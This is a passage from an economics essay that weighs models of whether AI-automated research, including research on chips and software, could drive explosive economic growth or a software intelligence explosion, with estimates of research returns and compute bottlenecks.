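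Erdil and Barnett reply that research cannot explain most of the variation in TFP across countries and over time, because too many other things affect it. Jones himself gives the example of Italy and Spain, where TFP fell for two decades, though nobody thinks the cause was a loss of knowledge. However, such cases are better evidence about why countries fall behind than about what drives growth in the leading economies over a century. Diffusion and learning by doing also depend on new ideas. Once every bakery has the best recipe and every baker has mastered it, both sources of growth stop until someone invents a better recipe.

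Research also depends on practice and imitation to raise productivity, and this matters more to whether automating research alone could transform growth. If AI produced recipes ten times as fast, bakers would still need time to learn each one, and other bakeries would still need to hear of it and decide to switch. The part of TFP growth that comes from practice and imitation would not necessarily speed up along with research.

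In later, preliminary work, Jones and Tonetti (2026) divide up past growth by breaking production into tasks and asking whether people or machines perform each one. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. TFP rose mainly because machines kept improving and took over a growing share of tasks. Many of those machines presumably came from research, so this doesn't contradict the larger estimates of research's role. But it suggests that research raised TFP largely by moving work from people to machines, a shift that the research-alone case restricts.

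### What past shares imply about a thousandfold rise in effort

All of these shares describe a period in which research effort grew slowly, by only about 4 percent a year on the measure that Bloom and colleagues use. An input can account for a small share of past growth either because it has little effect or because it grew slowly. Automation would change how fast research effort grows, so the elasticity is a better guide to the effects of automation than these shares are.

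Erdil and Barnett accept that their 0.12 could be too low. Even if research caused all TFP growth, they argue, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues would give research an elasticity of about 0.3, the same as capital's and half of labour's. The table shows what both figures imply for output once people have built the extra capital:

| Elasticity of research | After capital adjusts | Output if effort rises 10-fold | Output if effort rises 1,000-fold | Extra growth if the 1,000-fold case takes 25 years |
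|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times | 6% a year |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 15% a year |

The lower row comes close to a transformative rate of 20 percent, and the upper row is consistent with Erdil and Barnett's concession that fully automating R&D alone would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They dispute the further claim that research would be the most valuable use of such a technology. Someone can agree with them about that and still expect research alone to produce the fastest growth in history.

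Speed matters as much as the elasticity. If the economy absorbed the same gains in ten years, the extra growth would be about 15 percent a year in the upper row and 41 percent in the lower one. But people would have to build a much larger capital stock within the decade. Ten years also looks optimistic because Fieldhouse and Mertens found a lag of 8 to 15 years between research budgets and productivity, although AI might shorten the research part of that lag.

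Erdil and Barnett say that anyone who expects AI to reverse the historical pattern needs a compelling reason. They reject the two usual reasons, that AI will improve its own software and that it will master research before other jobs. No one has estimated these elasticities for anything close to a thousandfold rise. In a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Phil Trammell warns that progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine the results.

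The historical measure of research effort includes equipment as well as people, and Erdil and Barnett point out that much research needs both. Having a thousand times as many virtual scientists in the same number of laboratories would increase research effort by much less than is assumed in the table.

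## Machines do the research, people do the producing

The calculations so far took a tenfold or thousandfold rise in research effort as given. When machines do the research, effort depends on how many machines the economy can build, and better technology lets people build more of them. For example, a cheaper battery makes the economy richer, so it can afford another data centre, whose machines design the next battery.

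### The feedback from output to research

Trammell and Korinek put this loop into a simple model. People still do the producing, so output is roughly proportional to A × L, the level of technology times the number of workers. In research, machines can replace people, so research effort now depends on the stock of machines. An economy that produces twice as much can afford twice as many machines, so research effort is also proportional to A × L. Putting that into the idea production function gives

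growth rate of technology = θ × (A × L)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × L^λ × A^(λ − β)

Technology now appears with the exponent λ − β. If β is larger than λ, each advance still slows the next, though less than with human researchers. If λ is larger than β, each advance speeds up the next, and growth becomes explosive in the strict sense. Since r is λ/β, growth explodes only if r exceeds 1.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose a discovery raises technology by 1 percent. Output rises by 1 percent and pays for 1 percent more research machines, which eventually raise technology by another r percent. That gain pays for more machines, and so on. If r is 1/3, the rounds add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ..., or 1.5 percent. If r is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before and the sum has no limit.

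The steady growth rate follows from the same balance as before. Write n for population growth. Research effort now grows at g_A + n, so growth holds steady when λ × (g_A + n) = β × g_A, which gives

g_A = n × r / (1 − r)

With human researchers, steady growth is n × r, so automating research multiplies it by 1 / (1 − r). The table assumes that population grows by 1 percent a year.

| r | Steady growth, human researchers | Steady growth, machine researchers | Multiple |
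|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33% | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| 3/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% | 10 |
| Above 1 | r% | None, because growth keeps rising | – |

If r is about 1/3, the usual estimate, automating all research raises the steady growth rate from a third to half of the population growth rate. Technology then doubles in about 140 years instead of 210. Both rates are below today's because research effort has recently grown much faster than the population, which cannot continue forever. If the population stops growing, both rates fall to zero. A permanent tenfold rise in the growth rate would require an r of 0.9.

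These figures somewhat understate the feedback. The model treats a 1 percent rise in A as a 1 percent rise in output per worker, but the estimates of r are based on TFP, and a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7 percent once investment has responded. When technology is measured by TFP, Trammell and Korinek's condition for explosive growth is λ / (1 − α) > β, where α is capital's share of income. With α at 0.4, growth explodes if r exceeds 0.6.

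An r of 1/3 is still well below the threshold. Automating research then raises steady growth in output per person from about 0.56 to 1.25 percent a year, again with population growth of 1 percent. But the value of about 3/5 that Trammell and Korinek take from Ekerdt and Wu, who adjusted for the falling ability of researchers, is right at the threshold. Someone who accepts that adjustment should be much less sure that growth would stay bounded.

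Crossing the threshold would not make growth fast right away. In the simpler version of the model, with a λ of 1, a β of 0.8 and a constant population, growth takes 225 years to reach 20 percent if it starts at 2 percent, and 25 years if it starts at 10 percent. How soon an explosion matters therefore depends a lot on the size of the initial boost to research.

The same feedback operates when machines take over only some of the research. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021 and estimated how much progress depended on computing and how much on researchers' skill. They concluded that a competitive research sector using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research is now. If all American research worked that way, productivity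 growth would eventually be 1.7 to 2 times its average over the past 70 years.

That is a bigger gain than Trammell and Korinek get from full automation, largely because of different assumptions about how quickly ideas get harder to find. To illustrate the mechanism, Besiroglu and colleagues use a value equivalent to a β of 0.5, whereas Bloom and colleagues estimated 3.1 for the American economy. Computer vision is also unusual because researchers can run most experiments on a computer.

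### The surge as computing power moves into research

Steady growth rates apply to the very long run. Before then, research effort can rise much faster than output, because the economy can devote a larger share of its machines to research.

The chips available in early 2026 could support an estimated 10 million virtual researchers. Epoch AI put the computing power of Nvidia chips in existence at the end of 2024 at about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, growing 2.3-fold a year, which implies roughly 10^22 by early 2026. Trammell and Korinek divide this by 10^15 operations a second, Joseph Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain. The result assumes that AI software would use its computing as efficiently as the brain does, and nobody knows the brain's figure to within a factor of ten.

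A broader count gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and puts world capacity above 15 million H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second, which by Carlsmith's estimate could run about one virtual researcher.

Ten million virtual researchers would only double the world's research workforce. With a λ of 1, that would raise technology growth from 1 to 2 percent. A tenfold rise in research effort would require 90 million, which would take two more years to reach if the stock kept tripling annually, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025.

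Much of this capacity now goes to uses other than research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading AI developers were using about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI split its share about evenly between research and serving customers. In a strict version of the research-alone case, AI does no ordinary work, so nearly all of the world's AI chips would be free for research.

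The computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth in computing power may understate the growth in virtual researchers, because running an AI agent also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

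People still have to make the chips, build the data centres and supply the power. Trammell and Korinek argue that there is still room for a large surge, because information-processing equipment takes less than 2 percent of American GDP. A rough calculation shows how long that room might last. If each dollar buys 35 percent more computing every year, spending must rise about 1.85-fold a year for purchases of computing to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Starting from $0.5 trillion, spending would reach 17 percent of today's GDP in just under four years, when yearly purchases of computing would be about 30 times as large as at the start.

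Spending could not continue at that pace for much longer. After that, research effort could grow only as fast as total output grows and chips and software improve. So in the model, a surge of some years is followed by a decline, unless r is above the threshold or the surge leads to machines that can take over production.

### A century of progress in ten years

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a much bigger surge. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they ask how far technology would advance in the decade after AI starts contributing as much to research as all human researchers combined.

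In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting larger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI software still becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing power available to run it doubles, so the number of virtual researchers grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

They then put the conservative figure into the idea production function, with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. With these values, research effort that grows by 4 percent a year, about the historical rate, gives technology growth of 1.25 percent a year. If effort instead grows fivefold a year, they find that technology ends the decade about 50 times as advanced as it began, a gain that would have taken more than 300 years at the historical rate. Solving the equation with these inputs gives a somewhat smaller factor, between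 33 and 41, depending on whether total effort starts at the human level or at twice that. All of these factors imply average growth of more than 40 percent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse get this result without a high r. Their values give an r of 0.31, about the same as the estimate that gave Trammell and Korinek steady growth at only half the rate of population growth. The results differ because MacAskill and Moorhouse let research effort grow fivefold a year for ten years, regardless of output, while in Trammell and Korinek's long run it grows only as fast as output.

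The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. Every row starts with a growth rate of 1.25 percent and the human level of effort.

| Assumptions | Technology after ten years (start = 1) | Years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Effort grows fivefold a year | 33 | 280 |
| The same, but laboratories and other physical inputs stay fixed | 8.4 | 170 |
| Software improves 2.5-fold a year, with no new chips | 4.8 | 130 |
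| Growth rises only with the logarithm of effort, and ideas do not get harder to find | 2.4 | 70 |
| Growth rises only with the logarithm of effort, and ideas get harder to find | 1.6 | 40 |

The first row assumes either that physical inputs such as laboratories, test sites and technicians increase ten-million-fold along with thinking, or that research needs no more of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise the problem and suggest a second version in which thinking accounts for 70 percent of research effort and physical inputs for 30 percent, roughly the shares of research spending that go to labour and to everything else. If physical inputs don't grow, thinking has to grow about 43 percent faster to sustain the same rate of progress.

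The second row uses that version, and technology still advances by well over a century's worth of progress. But the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs at 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity were 0.5 with the same weights, unlimited thinking could raise research effort at most 3.3-fold. Technology growth would then rise at most about 2.5-fold and begin to fade. The optimistic result therefore depends above all on physical inputs growing, or on thinking being a good substitute for them.

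MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect that AI researchers could produce a century of progress quickly, despite the need for physical experiments. Some fields, such as mathematics and computer science, need few experiments. In other fields, AI researchers could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the most informative experiment to run. People could move into laboratory work under the direction of AI scientists. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress requires a thousandfold rise in research effort. Even if physical limits raise that to ten thousandfold, their conservative scenario supplies a thousand times more than is needed.

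These are good reasons to think that a shortage of laboratories would not stop progress altogether, but they are weaker as an argument about the whole economy. Mathematics and simulation could advance by a century without house building or nursing advancing as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that average progress across fields doesn't translate directly into TFP, because sectors that become very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

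The last two rows concern a different assumption, about how research effort affects progress far beyond the range of the data. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. A ten-million-fold increase would give the world the equivalent of about 100 trillion researchers, or more than 12,000 for every person alive. The λ of 0.75 implies that every tenfold increase in effort multiplies the pace of progress by 5.6, no matter how large the effort already is, but nobody has evidence that this holds at such a scale.

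MacAskill and Moorhouse test a more cautious formula, suggested by Trammell. It assumes that research tasks that can be split among many researchers get done first, and that the remaining tasks increasingly have to be done one after another. Growth then rises with the logarithm of research effort, so every tenfold increase in effort adds the same number of percentage points. They also drop the assumption that ideas get harder to find. In this model, technology growth rises 13-fold by the end of the decade, from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year.

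Growth reaches that seemingly transformative rate only gradually, so the whole decade brings about 70 years of progress from the table's starting rate. Restoring MacAskill and Moorhouse's own β of 2.4 reduces this to about 40 years, or average growth of nearly 5 percent a year. They concede that on this formula "the case no longer seems clear", but still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. The logarithmic formula is no better supported by data than theirs, but the gap between 33-fold and 1.6-fold shows how much of the result comes from extending a curve far past the evidence.

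### How machines could raise r

If the surge ends, the outcome depends on whether r passes the threshold, and r might be higher for machines than for people. By Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, copying the best researcher would bring r just to the threshold once the extra investment is counted. Any further advantage would push r past it.

Larger and better connected systems might provide that advantage by raising λ. Trammell and Korinek compare human researchers to a population in which everyone has to live on a separate farm. An economist who had only seen such a population would underestimate what additional people could achieve once they could gather in laboratories and cities.

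Research effort could more than double if twice as much computing produces a cleverer researcher instead of a second identical one. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. One chess game is weak evidence about research, though, because a crowd of researchers can divide up the work instead of voting on every step.

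Without the ability adjustment, better integration alone would have to raise λ above 1.44 at a β of 2.4, even after allowing for extra investment. Doubling the number of machines would then have to raise the pace of progress at least 2.7-fold, whereas it is optimistic to assume that doubling the number of human researchers would even double the pace.

Some information comes only from using a technology, and the need for it could offset these advantages. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI itself may be an example. Language models improved quickly once developers learned to use the text of the internet, and further large gains may require records of what people learn on the job. That kind of information grows roughly with output, regardless of the number of virtual researchers. Useful research effort would then grow only about as fast as output, as in Trammell and Korinek's long-run case,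 even if computing power grew fivefold a year.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Growth might stay bounded even if ideas did not get harder to find. Suppose engineers need two years to build and test each generation of a battery, must see the results before starting the next, and can make each generation at most 20 percent better than the last. The battery then improves by at most 9.5 percent a year. Adding researchers may bring each generation closer to the 20 percent limit, but no number of researchers can exceed it.

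The fully endogenous models with a growth ceiling apply the same logic to the whole economy. With human researchers and a constant population, growth might stay well below the ceiling forever. In Trammell and Korinek's version with machine researchers, research effort keeps rising as the economy grows, so growth moves towards the ceiling and stays there.

The maximum growth rate might change if experiments became shorter or longer. Better instruments could cut the test from two years to one, which would raise the battery's maximum growth to 20 percent a year. Growth could accelerate without end if every advance in technology shortened experiments further, but it would slow if the remaining questions needed longer ones. Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about which is more likely. The answer probably differs by field, since a faster computer speeds up a simulation but not the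 ageing of a patient in a drug trial.

### Inventions that replace one another too quickly

Private firms also need to expect a profit from research. In models of creative destruction, an invention is worth roughly

yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly rate of replacement)

Suppose a new battery earns $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. If a better battery comes along every 20 years on average, the invention is worth $100 million. If one comes along every year, it is worth $9.5 million. A firm that has to spend $50 million on research would invest only in the first case.

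Trammell and Korinek point out that many models of this kind already assume that machines do all the research and still predict steady growth, because the limit is profit rather than research capacity. The two-stage model mentioned earlier, in which partial automation reduces growth, comes from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

But automation also makes inventing cheaper. If AI cut the cost of developing a battery from $100 million to $9.5 million, firms in the example could afford to replace one another every year instead of every 20 years. Competition would then allow a large one-time increase in the pace of invention. For invention to keep accelerating, its cost would have to keep falling relative to the profit it earns. Creative destruction is therefore a stronger argument against explosive growth than against a tenfold rise.

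Fast replacement may also change what firms try to invent. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining closely related ideas and combining distant ones. Close combinations usually work but gain little, while distant ones fail more often but gain more. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals, and a radical invention gives them more to build on. As machines take over more research tasks, firms may first attempt more radical inventions and then return to small improvements.

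Overall progress can still speed up in this model because small improvements come more often, but in some simulations the pace rises and then falls. Bazzichi and colleagues find that more automation makes firms less ambitious only under the assumption that radical inventions open up more opportunities for competitors than minor ones do.

Early evidence on how AI affects research is mixed. In a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. But after AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on those scientists had already mapped.

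## Research on chips and software

Better chips speed up research directly, whereas a better battery does so only by making the economy richer. If a new chip does twice as much computing for the same price, the same budget can run twice as many AI researchers, even if the economy has not grown. Software improvements can take effect even faster, because when developers halve the computing power needed to run an AI system, every data centre that installs the change can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has.

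Davidson and colleagues separate research on software and on chips from general research, which covers everything else, from batteries to drugs. They derive a condition for how much automation explosive growth would require, and in which parts of the economy.

### The condition for explosive growth

Growth becomes explosive if

f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A / (1 − α) > 1

Each f is an automated share, the fraction of tasks that machines perform in production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or general research (A). Each r gives the returns to one of these kinds of research, and 1 − α is labour's share of income.

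To derive the terms, suppose the number of AI workers that the world's chips can run rises by 1 percent. If AI workers do all software research, research effort in software also rises by 1 percent, and software eventually becomes r_S percent more efficient, so the same chips can run r_S percent more AI workers. If AI workers do only a fifth of the tasks, the gain is a fifth as large. Hardware works the same way, except that the gain is more computing per dollar.

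General research adds AI workers by making the economy richer. It raises TFP by f_A × r_A percent, and dividing that by 1 − α gives the rise in output, including the effect of the investment that follows. AI workers in production raise output directly, by f_Y percent once investment has caught up. In both cases, the number of chips people can afford rises by the same percentage as output. If the four gains add up to more than 1 percent, every increase in the number of AI workers leads to a larger one, and growth keeps accelerating.

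Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6. In the research-alone case people do all the production, so f_Y is zero:

| What machines do | Total (explosive above 1) |
|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0.53 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.0 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.0 |
| 17% of software research and 17% of hardware research | 1.0 |
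| All research of every kind | 6.5 |

Automating a fifth of chip research would bring the economy to the threshold, while automating every medicine, energy and materials laboratory would bring it only about halfway there. The formula assumes that tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 1, but Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough.

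### Exploding computers in an ordinary economy

In this model, if machines do software and hardware research while people do general research and production, the number of AI workers can grow without limit while GDP stays flat. The AI workers design better chips and AI systems, which then design still better ones, but they don't work on other goods, such as batteries or houses.

The formula shows how much GDP depends on the share of general research that machines do. People still do all the production in this table, and the figures are long-run effects, after research and investment have had time to respond:

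| Share of general research automated | Output if AI workers increase 1,000-fold | Output if they increase a million-fold | Yearly growth in AI workers needed for 20% GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged | no amount is enough |
| 5% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | about 930-fold |
| 50% | 6 times | 40 times | 2-fold |
| 100% | 40 times | 1,600 times | 1.4-fold |

Progress in chips and software can therefore supply the growth in research effort that the optimistic scenarios require. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of virtual researchers grows fivefold a year, and a feedback loop in computing would explain how that growth could continue. But the rest of the economy benefits only if those researchers can also do most of the work in medicine, energy and manufacturing research, including the laboratory work other than thinking.

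AI systems might also get better mainly at improving AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in general. An AI system can try thousands of ways to make a program run faster and measure each result within minutes, but it has no such quick test for a business plan or a drug. AI could therefore improve much faster at writing AI software than at other work. Cunningham and colleagues add that the line between narrow and broad is less sharp in practice. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, so rapid progress there would have some effect on the economy, though a very uneven one.

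### An explosion within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. In it, machines do all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in hardware research, general research and production. The model reaches infinite output within six years.

These shares give a total of 1.33 in the formula, of which software contributes 1.0, hardware 0.25, and production only 0.05. Without production the total would still be 1.28, so growth also explodes in the research-alone version of the scenario, though somewhat later.

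Six years is much shorter than the decades or centuries an explosion can take in a model of the whole economy. Part of the reason is that computing power and AI software already improve several times faster than anything else in the economy. The six-year figure also depends on investment rates that Davidson and colleagues call unrealistic. Lower investment would not change the total of 1.33, but it would delay the explosion because people would buy chips more slowly.

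Even in this scenario, GDP would grow far less than computing. With 5 percent of general research and 5 percent of production automated, a million-fold increase in AI workers would eventually raise output about 2.9-fold. For most of the six years, the explosion would probably be visible in data centres but hard to detect in the national accounts.

### Whether chips keep improving as they have

Hardware easily reaches the threshold because its r is 5. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives similar figures. Historically, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research halved the cost of computing about seven times. Between 2006 and 2022, it halved about five times for the graphics chips used in AI. Eth and Davidson warn that both figures may be somewhat too high.

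A lower r_H would matter a lot for partial automation. Machines would have to do a third of software and hardware research to reach the threshold if r_H were 2, or half if it were 1, instead of 17 percent. The six-year scenario depends much less on r_H. Its total would still be 1.18 with an r_H of 2, because software alone contributes 1.0.

The historical record also comes from a period when people kept building new and more expensive chip factories. A software improvement can spread to every data centre in days, but a better chip must first be manufactured. Suppose the world has 100 chips and its factories replace 25 of them each year. A design that doubles performance then raises total computing power by only 25 percent in the first year, and takes four years to double it.

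Some better chip designs can be made on existing production lines, while others need new machinery or a new factory, which people would have to build. If construction takes about the same time for each generation of chips, it mainly delays the explosion. If each generation also needs a more expensive factory, the cost uses up part of the gain, and the effective r_H is below 5.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a broader version of this objection in their Epoch AI essay. They argue that AI could speed up the supply of chips only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply the chipmakers too. A scenario in which AI automates only research excludes that wider use by assumption. AI could design a better machine for etching silicon, but people would still have to assemble, deliver and maintain it.

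This is a strong objection to a hardware explosion within a few years. It is weaker as an argument that chip research would achieve little, because chip factories already replace and expand the world's stock of computing every year. Better designs would make each year's production more valuable even if factories made the same number of chips.

### Whether software can improve itself

Software matters most for a fast explosion because improving it doesn't require building factories. An explosion driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is usually called a "software intelligence explosion".

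Eth and Davidson illustrate the idea with AI researchers who write papers. One researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair needs three months, and progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is again an r of 1, where each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last.

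Progress can be very fast whether r is above or below 1. If software efficiency first doubles in a month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year before progress slows to a more ordinary pace. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the doubling times keep shrinking until the software approaches some physical limit.

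Past estimates of r for software lie on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson report central values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raise the overall estimate for AI to between 1 and 4 for two reasons. Most of the data cover only the efficiency of training, which leaves out improvements developers make afterwards, such as giving systems tools. Measures of efficiency also barely capture new abilities, which have done more than lower costs to make AI useful. Eth and Davidson estimate, by judgement rather than measurement, that each of these factors could double r.

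Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill think the data are too weak to settle the question. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they point out that one common method measures a field's research effort by counting its published papers. For language models, such a count leaves out research on image recognition, from which they borrow heavily. Measuring staff and computing power at AI companies instead leaves out academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect academic effort has grown more slowly than company effort, in which case the true r is higher than company data suggest.

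They also doubt that the idea production function applies when the number of researchers rises by orders of magnitude within a few years, because the function leaves out the time researchers would spend waiting for experiments to finish.

### Experiments need computing power too

AI companies test new ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing power for the final training runs of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers grows rapidly, but the number of chips available for their experiments stays fixed.

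Erdil and Barnett see a sign of this limit in the history of AI. Among the software fields for which data exist, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, both about three- to fourfold a year. Computing power may therefore have driven much of the progress that other estimates credit to researchers.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much difference this could make using OpenAI's data from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Total research inputs rose about 3.2-fold a year if computing is weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, roughly their shares of research spending. Software efficiency for language models rose about threefold a year, which gives an r just below 1.

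But in a software explosion, AI would increase only the part of these inputs that comes from staff. If sigma between thinking and experiments is 1, two thirds of the inputs stay fixed, and the r that counts is a third as large:

| Field and measure of research effort | Estimated r | r with experiments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, published papers | 1.26 | 0.42 |
| Language models, published papers | 1.89 | 0.63 |
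| Language models, staff and computing at OpenAI | 0.96 | 0.32 |

All three values are below 1, although the paper-based range for language models extends to 1.07. Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction for the same problem, lowering their estimate from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

If sigma is below 1, even unlimited thinking can speed up research only so much. Erdil and Barnett mention an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argue that a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a value of about 0.83, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That figure is what the standard formula gives when thinking and experiments have equal weight. The cap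 is much lower if experiments have a weight of two thirds:

| Sigma | Maximum speed-up, equal weights | Maximum speed-up, experiments weighted two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

A cap on research effort rules out an explosion but may still allow a large surge. If r, λ and β all equal 1 and automation immediately raises research effort to the cap, software would become about 36 times as efficient in the first year with a 32-fold cap, and about 4 times as efficient with a 2.6-fold cap. The second figure is only slightly better than the threefold gains of recent years.

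No one knows which row of the table applies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate sigma from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a sigma of 2.58, which means the companies could easily substitute computing and researchers for each other.

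But the companies' best models also grew, so an experiment on a model of nearly that size needed more computing power every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, they found that the cost of each one had risen faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on the experiments, as one would expect if researchers cannot do without them. The estimate of sigma fell to about zero, the value for goods that are useful only together, such as left and right shoes.

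Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also assumed that computing for research was always a third of computing for training, because they knew the ratio for only one company in one year. If the ratio changed a lot over the decade, the estimate of zero could be badly wrong. Because of these limits, the study is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for estimating it.

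### Whether small experiments are enough

Whether a shortage of computing would hold back software research depends mostly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. More efficient software reduces the computing needed to run both experiments and AI researchers. Eth and Davidson argue that if better algorithms made it possible to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. The numbers of AI researchers and experiments could then grow together on the same chips, and the shortage of computing would largely disappear.

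Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version assumes instead that developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models, and that the experiments that matter are close in size to the best model. Each of these experiments still takes about the same share of the available chips, so better software never increases the number that developers can run.

In the six-year scenario, the total is 1.33 if experiments get cheaper as fast as software improves. If experiments make up two thirds of software research and become more plentiful only through better chips and higher spending, the total is about 0.88 and growth does not explode. Automating a little more hardware research would reverse that result. If software research were fully automated and people still did all general research and production, machines would have to do about 8 percent of hardware research for growth to explode. But growth would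 then depend on better chips, which factories take time to produce.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think small experiments could yield substantial progress. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch design flaws before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little training, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

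The evidence from past algorithms is less encouraging. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. In another study, Hans Gundlach and others retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of the scale of training. The rest came from changes whose benefits grow as developers use more computing power, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how many new gains of that kind researchers could find.

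Training the most capable models has also taken months, and if each generation can design only a modestly better successor, training time would limit how fast models improve. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. For example, a 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain to spend on making the model more capable. They expect training time to delay a software explosion without preventing it, provided each run can be shorter than the last.

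### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

Most of these estimates treat AI research as already fully automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead models the period in which machines take over one task after another. In that model, both capability (the share of AI research tasks that machines can do) and efficiency (how much they produce on those tasks with a given amount of computing) have to improve fast enough.

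Making machines more efficient at research tasks cannot substitute for automating more of those tasks, or vice versa. People who choose research directions would still limit progress if machines became enormously efficient at writing code but could never make those choices. If machines learned to do every task but never became more efficient, developers would only spread the same computing power over more tasks.

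Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. After adjusting for the share of the gain that came from software and the share of research tasks that are long, Tadepalli finds returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1. Returns for efficiency are only 1.07. Because both figures are uncertain, Tadepalli repeats the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the plausible ranges. A software explosion occurs in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80 percent.

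Tadepalli makes clear that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten and account for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that experiments would hold research back. On the other hand, it includes AI with better research judgement than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

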